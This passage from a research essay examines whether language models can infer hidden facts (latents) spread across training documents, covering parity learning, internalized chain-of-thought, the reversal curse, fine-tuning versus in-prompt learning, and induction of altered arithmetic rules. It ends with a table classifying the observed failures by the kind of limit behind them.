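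Parity is the best candidate for a fundamental limit on inferring latents that the data determine, though the case for it rests partly on the belief that no better algorithm exists. It is hard because a nearly right guess predicts no better than a random one. Real latents probably aren't often like this. If City 50337 is Paris, a model that mistakes it for Lyon will predict its distances much better than one that mistakes it for Tokyo, so training can approach the right answer gradually. A developer who has deleted a hazardous fact shouldn't expect the remaining hints to be as unhelpful as parity data.

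### Training with the intermediate steps

The problem becomes much easier if the training data show partial results. Kim and Suzuki split a large parity into a tree of small ones, each combining two earlier values. To learn the parity of eight secret bits out of 16 from final answers alone, a model has to find the right set among 12,870. With the intermediate values, it only has to find the right pair at each step, from at most 231 candidates. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can then learn the task in one gradient update.

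Later work has extended this result. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better guarantee for parities of all the input bits with written steps than without them, though the poor guarantee without steps doesn't prove that training must fail. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) lets the order of the steps vary between examples. In its experiments, transformers still learned the parity, and the data and training they needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of secret bits.

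These models write their steps out before they answer, which tests of inductive out-of-context reasoning don't allow. Two papers from 2026 remove the written steps. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, train a model on all the intermediate values and then hide them one level of the tree at a time. For eight secret bits, this takes three stages. The finished model gives the answer in a single pass, and they prove it needs only a polynomial number of examples. The proof depends on a simplified transformer with a custom attention mask and rounded weights.

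Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a one-layer model in *Learning through Internalization*. They also trained transformers to simulate simple machines, such as a counter that resets to zero at a certain number. As the models learned to skip more of the written steps, they became less accurate on inputs from a different distribution, possibly because a model that answers directly has learned a shortcut that works only on the kind of input it trained on. At the same total size, wider models learned to skip steps more reliably than deeper ones. This is a little surprising, because one would expect extra layers to replace the missing steps.

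Together, the proofs suggest that the difficulty is in finding the solution, not in storing or running it. A transformer can compute a parity in a single pass, but training can reach that solution by one route and not by another.

That approach isn't available in Parity Learning, though. A list of running totals for A + B + C starts with the value of A, so whoever writes the list already knows the latent. Scattered evidence in real training data won't come with the intermediate steps written out.

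But the hardness results apply to learners that never compare documents, and a model could write the solution itself. It could read two documents side by side, note that E must be 1, and then train on that note. It would then have carried out a step of Gaussian elimination in text.

### What fine-tuning misses and the prompt makes easy

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, but with stated facts instead of parities. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either by fine-tuning it on a set of documents or by putting the documents in its prompt.

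One of their tests was on the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues had found that a model fine-tuned on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. Their training data described invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film called *A Journey Through Time*. For some of these people, the name always came before the description in training, and the test gave the description and asked for the name.

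Gemini got nearly all of the reversed questions right when the documents were in the prompt. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, far below the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers, because it always chose names that had come at the end of a training sentence. It had learned which names tend to follow a description, and this overrode whatever it had learned about Daphne Barrington.

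The results on invented facts of other kinds were less extreme:

| Test | Example | Fine-tuning | Documents in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed comparisons | "Femp are more dangerous than glon", so glon are less dangerous | Worse | Better, by a smaller margin than with the celebrities |
| Syllogisms | All glon are yomp and all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp | Somewhat above chance | Much better |
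| Reversals within a large body of connected facts | Dogs are a type of mammal, so mammals include dogs (with nonsense words) | Above chance | Better |
| Categories with only one stated fact | Everything that follows from a category's parent | Poor | Hardly better |

The third row shows a partial exception to the reversal curse. When a fact belongs to a larger structure, other documents can support its reverse, so fine-tuning alone partly recovers the reverse. The last row shows that not every inference is easy even when the documents are in the prompt.

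Lampinen and colleagues then had a language model write out inferences before the fine-tuning. It produced some by rephrasing or reversing one sentence at a time, and the rest by taking the whole dataset in its prompt and working out what each document implied in combination with the others. Fine-tuning on the original documents plus these inferences brought the celebrity score close to the score from putting the documents in the prompt, and on several tests it scored higher than prompting did.

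The original documents already implied everything in the added text, so the first round of fine-tuning didn't fail for lack of information. The base model could also make the inferences, since it did so when the documents were in its prompt. The failure came from how fine-tuning stored the facts, and better training data largely fixed it. This is strong evidence against a fundamental limit on reversals and simple deductions, although it comes from one model and mostly from nonsense words.

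The evidence is less directly relevant to inductive out-of-context reasoning. The answer to each test question followed from one stated fact or a short chain of them, whereas no single document in Locations is enough to infer Paris.

The reversal curse also doesn't seem to explain the failures in the five tasks. In Functions, GPT-3.5 was trained only to predict outputs from inputs, yet it could also find inputs from outputs. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that it could do this because the functions were simple and the model had already learned how to invert them in pretraining. It could also pick the code name that matched a definition, but that question listed five names, so the model could have checked each name against the definition in the familiar direction, without having to recall a name from its definition.

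### Why the prompt lost in 2024 and won in 2025

In the 2024 experiments, GPT-3.5 did worse on all five tasks with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning, the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found. On Parity Learning it essentially failed, and even with 200 documents it couldn't continue the training task itself.

The two comparisons differed in how much data each method received, but this can't be the main reason for the reversal. Lampinen and colleagues put the whole dataset in the prompt, or an eighth of it for the largest datasets, which contained some repetition. GPT-3.5's prompt contained at most 200 documents, while its fine-tuning data included up to 32,000 relevant ones. However, going from 10 to 200 documents in the prompt barely helped, and 200 parity documents contain far more than enough information to determine eight values.

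The kind of inference probably matters more. To reverse a statement about Daphne Barrington, the model has to find one sentence in the prompt and read it the other way round, and transformers are good at this sort of lookup. To solve for eight variables or average 200 coin flips, it has to combine many documents in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps. Fine-tuning spreads the same work over hundreds of small weight updates.

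Both results can be true, because fine-tuning is better at accumulating many weak pieces of evidence for the same conclusion, while putting facts in the prompt is better for combining a few of them in a way the training documents didn't.

The models and the choice of tasks also contributed to this result. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 when the evidence was in the prompt, so the result partly reflects a weak model. Treutlein and colleagues chose tasks that would show off learning from fine-tuning, didn't try to improve the prompts, and didn't let the model reason in writing. They suggest allowing written reasoning in future work. A current reasoning model that had 200 parity documents in its prompt and could reason in writing could probably solve for the variables, since the method is standard algebra.

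Data augmentation can only add what the model infers from the documents in its prompt. GPT-3.5, which couldn't identify a city from distances in its prompt, would have added wrong cities to the training set. A model that could identify the city would write "City 50337 is Paris" into the training data, so it would no longer need to infer the city during fine-tuning.

If a developer has filtered out a hazardous fact, having a model write inferences about the remaining documents makes the fact more likely to reappear. But it would reappear in plain text, where a second filter might catch it.

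### Can a model learn to be better at induction?

If fine-tuning can teach models the results of inference, perhaps it can also teach them to infer. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tested this on arithmetic with altered rules. In one variant every result changes sign, so 123 + 10 = −133. In another, two digits swap places throughout. There are nine such rules, and the model has to work out the current one from solved examples in the prompt, so the task tests in-context induction, not out-of-context induction.

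Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 sets of examples for each rule. Training on all nine rules raised accuracy much less on new problems than on the training problems, and accuracy on new problems with swapped digits fell by 21.4 points. When they trained the model on eight rules and tested it on the ninth, it mostly got worse or hardly improved. Negation was the clear exception, with a gain of 31.3 points when it was the rule left out. Training on a single rule made the model worse at the others.

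O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues conclude that training teaches surface patterns rather than induction. That seems right for this model and method, but the experiment used only one 7-billion-parameter model, one fine-tuning method and one random seed. Nine rules are also few for learning a general skill, because training on eight kinds of puzzle thousands of times each does little to push a model to learn how to approach a ninth.

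Some of the errors may not be failures of induction, because the examples can fit more than one rule. If the hidden rule swaps 2 and 8 and neither digit appears in the examples, no learner could infer the swap.

Results for stronger models also suggest that the ability isn't fixed. With 512 examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-5 got 87.2% of the problems right, compared with 38.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to about a fifth of them by coincidence. GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, so its score doesn't show that it could infer such a rule during training. But the score does show that one failed attempt to teach induction to a small model doesn't establish a limit for language models in general.

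### Which limit fits which failure

In the table below, "training" means that the documents determine the latent and no known result rules out inferring it, so the likely obstacle is how these models were trained or what they had already learned. For several rows, this conclusion comes from eliminating other explanations, which is weaker evidence than showing that a different training method works.

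| Failure | Kind of limit | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Parity with only even-length sums, or two unnamed coins with one flip per document | Missing information | Proof, but nobody has reported fine-tuning a model on either |
| Parity with hundreds of variables | Hard to find | Proof for learners that use noisy averages; with errors in the data, no efficient method is known |
| Parity with eight variables, about 80% correct | Training | Strong against the other two limits; the actual cause is unknown |
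| x + 5 described as x + 2 | Training | Weak; the same model learned x + 883, so exact constants were not out of reach |
| 3x + 2 missed by GPT-3.5 | Training | Fairly strong; Gemma learned it with an adapter on one layer and failed with adapters on all |
| 1.75x computed but described as 3.5x | Training; the model couldn't state what it had learned | Strong, but for one function in one run |
| Two newly learned functions composed | Training, or too many steps for a single pass | Weak; GPT-3.5 did better with examples in the prompt |
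| Ankara named as Istanbul | Training | Weak; the documents favour Ankara, but no one has tested a remedy |
| Exaggerated coin probabilities | Training | Strong that the data sufficed (1,500 flips, where about 120 are enough); weak on the cause |
| Unnamed mixture of two functions | Training | Strong that the documents determine both functions; weak on why the models couldn't report them |
| Numbers that stand for presidents, missed in some runs | Training | Strong; other seeds succeeded with the same kind of data |
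| A risk preference that depends on a cue, followed but not reported | Training; the model couldn't state what it had learned | Moderate; other models reported it better |
| New labels that don't carry over to new places | Training, given what the base model represents | Strong correlation in 11 models, but no direct test in a full-sized model |
| Reversed facts about invented people | Training | Strong; the same model succeeds from the prompt, and added inferences repair the fine-tuning |
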